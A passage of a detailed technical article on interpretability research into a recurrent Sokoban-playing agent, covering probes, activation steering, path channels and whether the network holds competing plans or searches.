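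The old route may not matter much here. The network receives the whole board at every tick, so it might plan from the changed board as it would at the start of a level. A comparison with the same level with the extra wall present from the start would help to settle this. If the new route took longer to form when an old one already existed, that would suggest the network first has to clear or overcome the old route.

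In another five levels, the researchers removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent's plan switched to the shorter route in three levels and stayed the same in the other two. In one of the three, the plan was to push a box up, right and down to its target, and it changed to pushing the box straight right after the wall was removed.

In the three levels where the plan changed, the old route would still have worked. This does not fit well with the version of the replacement account in which a route is swapped when it fails. The shorter route may have formed while the old one was still there and then displaced it, in which case two routes briefly competed for one box. Alternatively, the old route may have been unfinished or unstable, and the network may have dropped it before the new one formed. With only one picture per step, it is hard to tell these possibilities apart.

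Bush and colleagues conjecture that the plan stayed the same in two levels because the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. The timing slightly supports this, since removing the wall later gives the network more time to complete its first route. The plan changed in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step and in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, but not in the only level where it disappeared after the third. The five levels also have different layouts, though, which could just as well explain the difference.

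Taufeeque and colleagues later saw something similar in the longer-trained agent. Once the network has a valid route for a box, that route becomes stable and any others forming for the same box disappear. This would explain why a better route that opens up late is so unlikely to be chosen. It also suggests that the network need not label a route as complete, because a route that connects a box to a target may already be strong enough to keep others from growing.

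### The corridor test

The evidence so far consists of individual pictures. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs more time when the relevant part of the board is farther away. They built levels containing a corridor with only one entrance. A box and a target are at the far end, and another target is on the entrance square. A second box is next to the entrance, with the player beside it.

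The agent has to push this box out of the way, walk into the corridor and deal with the far box first. The obvious opening move, pushing this box onto the nearby target, blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve.

There were 80 levels for each corridor length. The researchers gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps before it could act, and recorded how many it needed to solve at least half of the levels:

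| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Total ticks before the first real move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

The article gives the second length as 6 when describing the levels but as 4 in its results. Six is more likely because it fits the regular spacing of the other lengths. The number of levels is also slightly odd. The article mentions eight original levels, which would give 64 with the eight rotations and reflections used elsewhere in the study, while ten would give 80.

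If the second length is indeed 6, each additional step accounts for about four more squares, roughly half the theoretical maximum of nine. This estimate is rough because the researchers varied the time in whole steps and the threshold of half the levels is arbitrary.

They also looked at the agent's plan in five of the levels with the longest corridor. They decoded the squares the player will step onto, so these pictures show the player's path and not a box route. At the third tick, the plan is to push the nearby box onto the entrance target. During the thinking steps, a path grows back from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the planned first move changes, and the player pushes the box aside. The agent solves all five levels with five thinking steps but none of them without thinking steps.

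Judging by the test, extra time helps because the network needs it to carry information from the end of the corridor to the entrance. Of the three accounts, this looks like replacement, since the agent has a plan for the nearby box and changes it when a conflicting path arrives. The delay depends on the length of the corridor, and a network choosing between two finished plans would have no obvious reason to take longer in a longer corridor.

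But the result doesn't rule out that "push it aside" was weakly active for the nearby box from the start and became the top-scoring option only when the path from the corridor arrived to support it. The pictures of the player's path can't settle this, because they too show only the top-scoring direction on each square.

### What average growth can reveal

To measure plan formation over more episodes, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of each of 1,000 episodes. They ran the probe after every tick and compared the decoded plan with what the agent went on to do. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same trend in the longer-trained agent.

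These averages cannot distinguish a plan that grows from one that changes. Suppose the final plan has six arrows. At an early tick, the network might have only three of them, all correct. Or it might have six arrows, four of them correct and two on a route that it later drops. If all directions count together, the scores are:

| Early plan | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three arrows, all correct | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
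| Six arrows, four correct | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both plans start with the same F1 and end at 1, but the network only has to extend its routes in the first, while in the second it has to replace part of one. Plotting precision at every tick would help to separate the two cases. Precision should start high if the early arrows are correct but incomplete, and low if many of them belong to routes that the network later abandons.

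Low early precision would not show whether competing routes coexist, because it could come from one wrong route that is later replaced or from a wrong route alongside a correct one. To tell these apart, researchers would have to count the levels with arrows for two incompatible routes at the same tick.

The longer-trained agent walks in circles early in a level, which offers another way to study how routes grow. Taufeeque and colleagues call this habit "pacing" and found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

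They then compared the plan during cycles on hard levels with the plan at the same time steps in other episodes, when the agent was not in a cycle:

| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Gain in F1 per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Cycles tend to start when the plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during them. On medium levels, F1 rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them. The distributions overlap, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some cycles may be accidental.

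Part of the difference may come from the comparison itself. A plan that starts with a lower F1 has more room to improve, and the researchers matched the steps by time but not by starting score. Pushing a box also removes an arrow from the plan, because that push is now done. The agent never pushes a box during a cycle but sometimes does outside one. If it pushed a box on two out of three steps outside cycles, this would explain the whole gap of 0.66 squares. It probably pushes less often than that so early in a level, but these pushes must account for some of the gap.

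A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the agent paces to gain time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 per step, while the penalty for a move was always 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so. The total time they spent standing still or walking in circles stayed about the same, so standing still had apparently replaced some of the circling.

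The network doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The agent may simply walk around when no push has enough support yet, and training could preserve this behavior because it gives the plan time to develop.

The growth figures are also net changes, so they don't show how much the network removes. A gain of two squares in one step could mean two new arrows, or five new arrows and three deleted ones. Four growing routes could produce the same average as three growing routes and one that the network is deleting. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to count new and deleted arrows separately, and check whether each lost route's replacement was already there.

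## Steering experiments and the finding of no simultaneous plans

A probe that predicts where a box will go doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose its moves. The information could be a by-product of some other computation. Researchers test this by "steering" the network. They add the probe's weights for one label, such as "up", to the activations at a square, which moves the probe's prediction for that square towards "up". If the agent then pushes a box up instead of right, those activations influence which way it pushes.

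Two groups have steered their agents into pushing boxes in directions they would not otherwise have chosen. Steering would work on a network that already held both routes, but it would also work on one that holds one route at a time and can quickly build another, so these results don't show that the agents held both at once. In May 2025, one of the groups reported finding no evidence of simultaneous plans.

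### The long way round

Bush and colleagues built 25 "Box-Shortcut" levels by hand, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. In each level, three boxes are next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. This simplified board shows how the researchers tried to change that:

```
     1  2  3  4  5
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    .  .  .  .  .
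3    P  B  ×  ×  T
4    .  .  .  .  .
```

The short route is three pushes right. The long route is one push up, three right and one down. At every step, the researchers add the probe's "never" vector to the squares marked ×, which lie on the short route. They also add the "up" vector to the box's own square until the agent pushes the box off it. If $g$ stands for the activations at a square and $w_k$ for the probe's weights for label $k$, then

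$$g' = g + w_k, \qquad w_k \cdot g' = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2.$$

The second equation shows that the label's score rises by the same amount at every square, however high or low it was before.

An attempt counts as a success only if the agent solves the level by the long route. For comparison, Bush and colleagues repeated the test with random vectors of similar size. They also built 200 "Agent-Shortcut" levels, in which the player can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and steered the agent in these levels with a probe for the player's path.

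| Layer steered | Box-Shortcut: probe vectors | Box-Shortcut: random vectors | Agent-Shortcut: probe vectors | Agent-Shortcut: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |

The box result is clearest in layer 3, where random vectors almost never work. In layer 1, the advantage over random vectors is only 25 percentage points. The figures for random vectors are averages over five sets, and results varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 14 points in layer 1 and 26 in layer 2.

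The random vectors are not designed to steer the agent onto the long route, but steering with them in layers 1 and 2 still led the agent to take it in about three levels out of ten. Presumably they sometimes disrupt the signals on the short route enough for the agent to take the long one instead. If so, the network can find the long route without steering that indicates where it starts.

Bush and colleagues also decoded the plan after four steps of steering. In their examples, the decoded plan shows the long route, including arrows on squares where they had added nothing. The network therefore fills in the rest of a route from its first arrow. But four steps are twelve ticks, enough time to build a route of ordinary length from scratch, so the examples don't show whether any of the route was there before the steering began.

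### With the short route left untouched

The main test uses the "never" vectors to discourage one route and the direction vector to encourage the other. When Bush and colleagues used the direction vector alone, the success rate fell, but much less in the Box-Shortcut levels than in the Agent-Shortcut levels. They suggest that the network plans the player's path largely by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes more by extending arrows.

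For boxes, adding one arrow at the start of the longer route is often enough to make the agent use it, even though the short route is still open and nothing has weakened its signals. This would be expected under the parallel-candidates account if the two routes compete at the box's square and the added arrow decides between them. It would also be expected if a route simply grows from whichever arrow is strongest at the box.

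A third explanation doesn't require the routes to compete. On the board above, once the player has pushed the box up, the box is three columns and one row from the target. Any route from there takes at least four pushes, and the rest of the long route takes exactly four. The steering therefore only has to cause one push, because an agent that planned afresh from the new position might well choose the rest of the long route anyway. In a level where walls separate the two routes, the agent might have to push the box back to rejoin the short one, which would also favour staying on the long route.

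Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the vectors by multiplying them by a constant, and added direction vectors on up to three squares of the long route. Very weak vectors had little effect, and very strong ones disrupted the network. Adding vectors on more squares helped when the vectors were weak and did harm when they were strong. If the network already represented the long route just below the level needed to win, a small push along the route might be expected to work well. The benefit of extra squares with weak vectors fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a network that was still building the route, since the added vectors would supply part of it.

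### One arrow in place of thinking time

Steering can also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 "Cutoff" levels with the same trap as their corridor test, in which pushing the first box straight onto the target at the entrance blocks the corridor. The agent solves none of these levels without thinking steps, but it solves the vast majority when given enough thinking steps.

The researchers tried to replace the thinking steps with a single arrow, which they added at every tick until the agent moved the first box. In one version, the arrow is on the entrance square and indicates that the player will step into the corridor. In the other, it is on the first box and points out of the way. Both versions let the agent solve levels it would otherwise lose, though the results depend on the layer.

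The arrow on the entrance square is more informative about how routes compete, because it does not specify where to push the box, yet the network still changes the box's route. This reproduces what the pictures of plan formation suggested, that a path arriving from the corridor can overturn the plan for the box at the corridor's entrance. It is strong evidence that a conflict can cause one route to replace another, but it does not show whether the new route was weakly active before the conflict arose.

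In layer 2, the arrow for the player works very well, while the arrow for the box does no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the arrow for the box works much better than the one for the player. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and updates box routes in layer 3. However, steering a box through layer 2 worked in 72.7% of the Box-Shortcut attempts, which complicates this inference. Those attempts included "never" vectors, which may explain much of their success. The results may also differ because the target in a Cutoff level is right beside the box, so the original push may be harder to override.

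### Steering on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted a method that would work at any point in a difficult level, not only in levels built around two routes. They report that the longer-trained agent needs a more precise intervention on such levels than the addition of a fixed vector. Theirs first measures the score and then adds only as much as is missing:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

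Here $h$ stands for the activations at the square, $p$ for the probe's weights for the desired direction, and $\alpha$ for the target score. If the score is 12 and $\alpha$ is 30, the formula adds 18 times $p / \lVert p \rVert^2$ to $h$. Because $p \cdot p / \lVert p \rVert^2 = 1$, the new score is exactly 30. This is the smallest change to the activations that reaches the target. If the score is already 34, nothing changes. The researchers also set the scores of the other four labels to zero.

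They applied this to the box's square, with $\alpha = 30$, and checked whether the agent pushed the box in the chosen direction. It did so in 49.3% of cases on average. The failures often made sense, because the agent tended not to follow an arrow that would trap the box, for example by pushing it against a wall that it would later have to leave.

To allow for this, Taufeeque and colleagues also calculated a "best-case" score. At each position, they tried all three directions that the agent would not have chosen and counted a success if any of them worked. The score was 82.5%, but three tries are bound to succeed more often than one. If each try independently had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one would work in $1 - 0.507^3$, or 87%, of positions. The best-case score therefore can't show that dead ends cause most of the failures.

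The same method had much less effect through the probe for the player's path, with 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case. So a box's planned route seems to matter more than the player's, which fits the game, since the player walks mostly to get behind a box.

Even the box probe is an imperfect tool for steering. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, steered the same agent by changing the network's box-movement maps. They succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. The gap was much larger for the player's moves, at 53.2% against 20.7%. The probe also gives weight to maps that merely accompany a route, so adding its vector changes more of the network than the researchers intend.

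### After the steering stops

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at what happens when they stop steering the agent. If they have steered it onto a poor route, it usually finds a better one and follows that instead. On an almost empty board, they steered the agent along a winding box route for the first four steps, and it then switched to a route with fewer turns.

This seems to conflict with the Box-Shortcut test, in which the agent follows an inferior route all the way to the target. But in that test the researchers keep adding "never" to the short route, so some of the steering continues until the episode ends. The version that uses only a direction vector is closer to what Taufeeque and colleagues did, and it works less often.

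When two routes are equally good, brief steering can have a lasting effect. In one level, the player can walk to a box by two equally long paths. Without steering, the agent takes three steps to the right, then comes back and goes left, wasting six moves. Steering with an arrow on either path during only the first step makes the agent commit to that path. An earlier draft describes a similar level in which a box has two equally good routes. There, arrows for the player's path had no effect, but arrows for the box made the agent commit to one route.

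The return to a better route could mean that the original route survived the steering. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that their interventions may fail because they change only one square, while the activations at other squares still contain contradictory information. If so, the network contains parts of two incompatible routes at the same time, although the researchers introduced one of them by steering.

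On the almost empty board, however, the agent is very unlikely to have stored the whole simpler route in advance, because that route starts from the situation after four steered steps, which the agent would not have reached on its own. It may have reused a partial route extending back from the target, but it must have built at least the connection to the box's new position.

### Stored or built on demand

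Steering therefore shows that the network can switch to a second route, but not that it had already stored one. If the network holds only the short route on the board above and the researchers add the "up" vector at the box, its usual route-extension process could lengthen the new arrow square by square until it reaches the target. If the network already holds the long route weakly, the same vector could strengthen it. In both cases, the agent would take the long route, and the decoded plan would show it after four steps.

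The results on hard levels make the first possibility more plausible. Taufeeque and colleagues tried every alternative direction at thousands of positions, and about half of the attempts worked. It seems unlikely that the network had stored a route for so many arbitrary pushes. Most likely it made the push and then planned from wherever the box ended up. In any case, their measure requires only one push in the chosen direction, not a complete second route.

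Timing could help show whether the network builds the long route on demand or has already stored it. If it builds the route on demand, the arrows should appear first near the steered square and spread outwards over several ticks, perhaps meeting another trail from the target. A stored route could strengthen along its whole length almost at once. Another test would be to clear the network's memory just before steering. If the long route then took noticeably longer to appear, the memory had probably held something that helped produce it, though clearing it would also remove other information about the board.

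Failure to steer would not show whether the network holds a second route either. The network might store that route in activations that the probe's vector barely affects, or the vector might be too weak to override the first route.

### A negative finding with low confidence

Taufeeque and colleagues first stated their conclusion about alternative plans in the May 2025 revision of their paper. The original version, from July 2024, covered only the agent's behaviour. An intermediate draft included steering, with slightly lower success rates (43.7% on average and 77.8% at best), but its conclusion doesn't discuss whether the network compares plans. The finding is about a month newer than the April 2025 article by Bush and colleagues, which the revision cites.

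The last of the revision's five findings, which the researchers mark as "low confidence", is that DRC(3,3) does not search. They define search as generating several plans, which may be partial, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest predicted value.

They found some evidence that the agent considers more than one plan. In the level mentioned earlier, the probe first shows the fourth box going down and right, and the agent later revises this route. But they found no evidence of multiple *simultaneous* plans, and no mechanism that compares plans by value.

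The claim that a network searches is separate from the claim that it holds several routes at once. A program can try one route, record its score, erase it and try the next, then follow the route that scored best. This meets the definition of search, though the program never holds two routes at once. A network might instead hold two routes together and keep the one with the stronger activations, even if activation strength has little to do with how well each route would turn out. That would fit the parallel-candidates account but might not count as search.

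Finding 5 fits the replacement account best, but it is based mainly on two failed attempts to detect search. It does not support the single-route account.

### The search for a value

In one of these attempts, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan. They trained linear probes on the recurrent layers to predict the network's estimate of total future reward. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer, and probes that averaged each feature map over the board explained 95.2% to 99.5%.

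They think these probes are probably counting the squares that the player will step on. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so in a level the agent will solve, the reward still to come depends largely on how many moves remain. The network may not need to evaluate routes separately to estimate that reward.

If the agent stored a separate value for each route, a probe that reads one square at a time might detect this as higher readings along a good route than along a bad one. Such probes explained between 41.0% and 79.2% of the variation, but the researchers found no pattern in the readings across the board that looked like the values of different plans.

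This test could easily miss such values, because every square gets the same label, the network's estimate for the whole situation. Suppose a box has two routes and the second takes the player four extra moves. Ignoring discounting, the second is worth 0.4 less. But if the agent is going to take the first route, the label on the squares of both routes is the value of the first, and the lower value appears nowhere in the training data.

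The network also would not need a separate number for each route's value in units of reward, because the strength of a route's activations could decide which route survives. Taufeeque and colleagues later argued in *Interpreting learned search* that the activations do work somewhat like a value function. They also found two routes for one box active at once in the same agent.

### Thinking time and the size of the search

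The other attempt was the behavioural study's comparison with the A* algorithm. The network's thinking time is only weakly related to the number of positions that A* examines. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that the network works differently, but they accept that it might search with a different heuristic.

Their version of A* estimates how far a position is from the solution by adding up the row-and-column distance from each box to its nearest target. This estimate ignores walls and can match several boxes to the same target. A* may therefore examine a huge number of positions when a wall forces a long detour, even though a network that detects the wall immediately would solve the level with little difficulty.

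More basically, the comparison provides little evidence about rival routes because A* does more work when there are more alternatives, while a convolutional network can extend five routes in the same time as one. The network's thinking time would then depend mainly on the length of the routes, even if it compared several. The weak correlation is therefore evidence against the network trying alternatives one by one in the same order as A*, but hardly any evidence against it holding them in parallel.

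Failing to observe simultaneous plans directly is only slightly stronger evidence against them. The probe was poorly suited to finding weak or brief alternative plans, so "low confidence" is appropriate.

### A disagreement about definitions

Bush and colleagues come to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They describe the agent's method as a learned form of search and say that it evaluates its plans. Much of the difference comes from what each group requires:

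| | Planning, according to Bush and colleagues | Search, according to Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | the agent forms plans of possible future actions | the process generates several competing plans, whole or partial |
| Evaluation | the agent predicts the consequences of its plans | the process evaluates the predicted outcome of each plan |
| Effect | the plans influence what the agent does | the process selects the plan with the highest value |

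An agent that forms one route, drops it because of an obstacle and builds another could satisfy the first definition. It would satisfy the second only if it also compared the two routes' values. Bush and colleagues write that an agent should arrive at its plan by evaluating different possible plans, but they don't require these plans to exist at the same time or the agent to score each one.

The two groups also use "search" differently. Bush and colleagues count a trail that grows from a box towards a target as an example of forward search. Taufeeque and colleagues would also require a choice between competing plans, although they describe the network's refinement of its plan as "akin to doing a heuristic search".

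The two groups largely agree on the observations. Both found routes that become longer and more accurate with extra computation and that the network later revises, and both found activations that control where the agent pushes boxes. Neither showed two complete routes for one box at the same tick. Bush and colleagues found two boxes with simultaneous routes to one target, but this need not contradict Finding 5. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as the agent's entire sequence of future actions, so they could treat the conflicting routes as a fault in one plan rather than as two competing plans.

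The difference in wording reflects an unresolved factual question about whether anything in the network evaluates a route before the route disappears. Bush and colleagues infer that something does, because better routes replace bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value that could explain such a choice and didn't find one. A network that simply erases a route when the route meets an obstacle would produce both results.

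## Reading routes directly from the network's channels

Taufeeque and colleagues found a way to read routes without a probe, which gives only one answer per square. They examined all 96 maps output by the longer-trained agent's three layers and found that many have a simple meaning on their own. For example, one map is active on squares from which a box will move right, and another on squares from which a box will move down. They call these maps path channels. They first posted the analysis in June 2025 and published the current version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

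Each direction has its own channels, so "right" and "down" can both be active on the same square at the same tick. On the small board with two equally good routes, a researcher can plot both signals tick by tick instead of using a classifier that picks only one.

### One channel, one direction

Taufeeque and colleagues name each channel by its layer, counted from zero, and its number. L1H13 is a box-right channel in the middle layer, and L1H17 is a box-down channel in the same layer. They sorted all 96 by hand:

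| Group | Channels | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Player movement | 10 | the same for the player |
| Combined | 29 | a mixture of two or more directions |
| Next move | 8 | the player's next move only |
| Objects | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The box-movement group has three channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right, spread over the layers. A square therefore has several "down" signals, which may differ between layers.

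Reading a channel requires correcting for its sign and its offset. Some channels, including L1H17, mark a planned push with a negative number, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. To find the shift, the researchers tried every offset of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one at which the channel best matched the contents of the board and the agent's later moves. The labels therefore still depend partly on what the agent did, but only through the choice of offset, which is made once for each channel. Once the offset is fixed, the reading at a square doesn't depend on whether the agent ever made the push.

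The network turns a box's route into moves in stages. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it, so the player-down channel L1H18 copies the box-down channel L1H17 one square higher. Four of the next-move channels then pick out the direction at the player's square. The other four spread that direction over the whole board, where the final part of the network reads it. The network outputs only one move, so the box channels could contain several routes without this showing in the agent's behaviour.

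### Testing the labels

An earlier result had suggested that single channels were worth reading. For the May 2025 revision of their behavioural paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a longer list of features with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each feature will have one clear meaning. Single channels predicted the next move better than these features did, by 5.9 F1 points on average, and about as well as linear probes. For "right", a single channel scored 91.7 and the probe 92.2. This comparison covers only the next move, not whole routes.

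Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the box channels reflect the future or only the present board. When they predicted the channels' activity from the board and the agent's later moves, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 66%. It fell to 21% when they used the board alone.

They also tested where the network keeps its memory between steps. They replaced the contents of one group of channels with what the network computes from the previous observation alone when it starts with an empty memory. This removed any older information from those channels and left only what the network can work out in a single step.

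| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row compares equal numbers of channels, since the two groups differ in size. In that comparison, losing the memory in path channels does about four times as much damage as losing it in the other group. If the network keeps a second route from one step to the next, the path channels are the most likely place for it. The test can't show how many routes they store, because erasing either one route or three would make the agent worse. It also can't detect competition between routes that begins and ends within one step, because the replacement contents come from a full step of computation.

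Steering gives only weak reason to prefer channels to probes. The box channels reach 86.3% (±2.1 points) and the earlier probe 82.5% (±2.5 points), so the error margins overlap. The next-move channels, which are closer to the output, reach about 99%. For studying rival routes, the main advantage of the box channels is that they keep the directions separate.

### Pushes soon and pushes later

Of the 20 box channels, 13 are short-term and seven are long-term, with at least one of each kind for every direction. Short-term channels are accurate for pushes up to about 10 steps ahead, while long-term channels are better for pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

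Taufeeque and colleagues measure this accuracy with the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the probability that the channel is more active on a square from which the agent will make the push in question than on one from which it won't. Chance is 50%, and the short-term channels score above 95% for the next ten steps. This still leaves room for false signals. If only one square out of 100 is due for a push, an AUC of 95% means that the channel is more active on about five of the other 99, on average, than on that square. Some of these five might be on routes that the agent later rejects.

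The long-term channels are the separate maps that hold a later push when two boxes cross the same square. Take the earlier example of a push right at move 5 and a push down at move 20. Leaving aside which channels use negative numbers, the activity on that square goes like this:

| Channel | Before the push right | Between the two pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term right | high | low |
| Short-term down | low | high |
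| Long-term down | high | fading |

For the hand-over, what matters is how the gates combine. In the full update, part of each channel's value comes from the old cell state. Replacing that state with its average at the start of every step lowers the solve rate by only about 21%, so the researchers mostly leave it out of their analysis. In the notation used earlier for the ConvLSTM, a channel's output is then roughly

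$$h \approx o \tanh(\mu + i\,u),$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $u$ is the new content, $i$ is the input gate and $o$ is the output gate. Before move 5, the long-term down channel already acts on the output gate of the short-term down channel. But the short-term right channel holds the input gate nearly shut, so hardly anything gets through.

With invented numbers, let $\mu = 0$, $u = 0.9$ and $o = 0.8$. The short-term down channel then outputs about 0.04 when the input gate is at 0.05, and about 0.54 when the gate is at 0.9. If "right" disappears and the gate opens, the output rises this way even if the long-term channel doesn't change.

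"Right" disappears after the push because the network receives a new picture with the player and the box in new places. Some of the encoder's weights detect these new positions and add a signal of the opposite sign, which deletes the planned move from the channel. In three of the four directions, the long-term channel then fades as the short-term one takes over, but the long-term up channel stays active.

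"Down" is low at first but rises when its turn comes, and the agent carries out both pushes, so this is a stored later move rather than a competing route.

Short-term right channels inhibit short-term down channels whether "down" belongs to a rival route or to a push planned for later. The same kind of inhibition between short-term channels selects one branch when a box has two. Unlike a rival route, a later push also has a copy in the long-term channels, which the inhibition doesn't affect. Adding up all the down channels, as some published pictures of the plan do for whole groups of box channels, would hide this difference. Looking at the short-term channels separately is a safer way to find rivals.

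A signal in a long-term channel doesn't prove that a push will happen later either. If the inhibition doesn't reach these channels, a route suppressed in the short-term channels could persist in the long-term ones for a while.

### How a route starts

Routes start from the encoder. Its two layers have 4×4 kernels and no nonlinear function between them, so they combine with each gate's 3×3 kernel into a single 9×9 filter. Taufeeque and colleagues calculated these combined filters, which show directly what each gate responds to in the picture.

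Many of the filters detect the player or a target, and some respond when one is several squares away in a particular direction. They place the first short segments of a route at boxes and targets, and similar segments for the player's path at the player. Since a 9×9 filter reaches about four squares each way, a segment can be several squares long before the recurrent layers extend it. On a very small board, these initial segments may already cover much of one or two routes.

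The filters apply to every box and target at once. The network does not represent the position after several pushes as a whole, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as considering each box separately. This may be why the other agent's plans sometimes began by sending two boxes to the same target. Starting a segment at each box does not force the segments to end in different places.

### Straight on and round corners

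From these segments, two kinds of learned weights make the routes longer. Straight extension kernels connect channels for the same direction, and turning kernels connect channels for perpendicular directions. Both work forwards and backwards. Here is an idealized version for a box-right channel $R$, where $D$ is a box-down channel and the subscripts give row and column:

$$R'_{r,c} = \phi\big(a R_{r,c} + s\,(R_{r,c-1} + R_{r,c+1}) + t\,(D_{r-1,c} + D_{r,c+1}) - N_{r,c}\big).$$

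The first term keeps an arrow that is already there. The terms with $s$ extend a route straight on. If a box moves right from column $c-1$, it arrives at column $c$ and can move right again. If the route already continues to the right from column $c+1$, a push right from column $c$ will bring the box there. The terms with $t$ do the same round a corner, after or before a push down. $N$ is a negative signal from obstacles, and $\phi$ stands for the effect of the gates. (The equation leaves out turns from and into upward pushes, as well as the inhibition between directions on one square.)

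The kernels therefore encode how a push changes a box's position. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, a model of how each action changes the game, although the network was not given one.

Straight and turning kernels together can give one route several continuations. On the following board, the direct way to the target is blocked, again with walls all round:

```
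     1  2  3  4  5
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    .  .  .  .  .
3    P  B  .  #  T
4    .  .  .  .  .
5    .  .  .  .  .
```

Consider only routes that start with a push right, and suppose that the network extends them by one push at a time:

| Extension | Above the wall | Below the wall | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up from row 3, column 3 | down from row 3, column 3 | turning |
| 2 | right from row 2, column 3 | right from row 4, column 3 | turning |
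| 3 | right from row 2, column 4 | right from row 4, column 4 | straight |
| 4 | down from row 2, column 5 | up from row 4, column 5 | turning |

The straight kernel also supports "right" at row 3, column 3, but the wall cancels it. The turning kernels activate "up" and "down" on that square, and each can grow into a complete route of five pushes. These competing routes come from a single arrow. The same weights support both turns, so the network needs no separate step to produce alternatives.

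There are false branches too. At row 2, column 3, the straight kernel supports another push up, towards the outer wall. The straight weights are much larger than the turning weights, so on a forward count alone this would beat the useful turn to the right. But a trail is also growing back from the target, and once it reaches row 2, column 4, the push right from column 3 gets support from both sides:

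$$t\,U_{3,3} + s\,R_{2,4},$$

where $U$ is the box-up channel. Growth from both ends thus does more than save time. It can also strengthen the branch that leads somewhere.

In practice, not every arrow branches like this. If they all did, open floor would soon fill with arrows. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report that routes first grow straight and then add turns near walls or near squares where a perpendicular direction is active. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets when the two are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart, which Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain. Because of this tendency, the idealized rule probably predicts more branches than the network forms.

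The weights are also less regular than the rule. The clear patterns of straight and turning extension are averages over many pairs of channels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels that link one box-down channel to another, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The average may well describe the kernels' combined effect, but a single kernel won't necessarily follow the equation.

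An experiment on larger boards gives some causal support for the role of these connections. The researchers replaced the final part of the network, which only fits 10×10 boards, with a small probe that chooses the next move. The agent then solved zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16, even with extra thinking steps. When they multiplied the weights that carry information between layers and ticks by 1.2, the agent solved zigzags up to 25×25. On a different 40×40 level, the route faded after 10 to 15 squares with the original weights but continued with the strengthened ones. So the strength of these connections limits how far a route can grow. But the change affected far more than the extension kernels, so it doesn't isolate their contribution.

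### Where growth stops

Negative signals stop the straight kernel from extending a route past the target. Some of these signals come directly from the encoder's filters for boxes, targets and the player, and they offset the positive signal from the extension kernels. A forward trail stops at a target, and a backward trail stops at the box. When a push moves the objects, the stopping points move with them, so a route doesn't grow back over squares the box has already left.

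At walls, the channels receive negative activation for impossible pushes. In the example above, this rules out "right" at row 3, column 3. The extension kernels can also carry the negative activation back along a route and erase part of it, which is how the network abandons some blocked routes.

The network can detect a wall directly ahead of the box more easily than whether the player can get behind the box. The box channels find paths from boxes to targets, while the player channels find the player's path to the boxes. A box route might therefore reach a target before the network has detected that the player can't make one of the pushes. That would fit the short but impossible routes that Bush and colleagues saw at the first ticks, but they studied a different agent, and nobody has traced such a case through the weights.

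### Traces of rejected routes

Taufeeque and colleagues list rejected alternative routes among the reasons why the agent's later moves don't fully predict its channel activity. How much of the activity belongs to such routes is unknown. The correlation is 66%, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, but the researchers also list other causes, such as the gradual growth of routes and the different coding of near and distant pushes. These other causes would lower the correlation even in a network that never had a second route.

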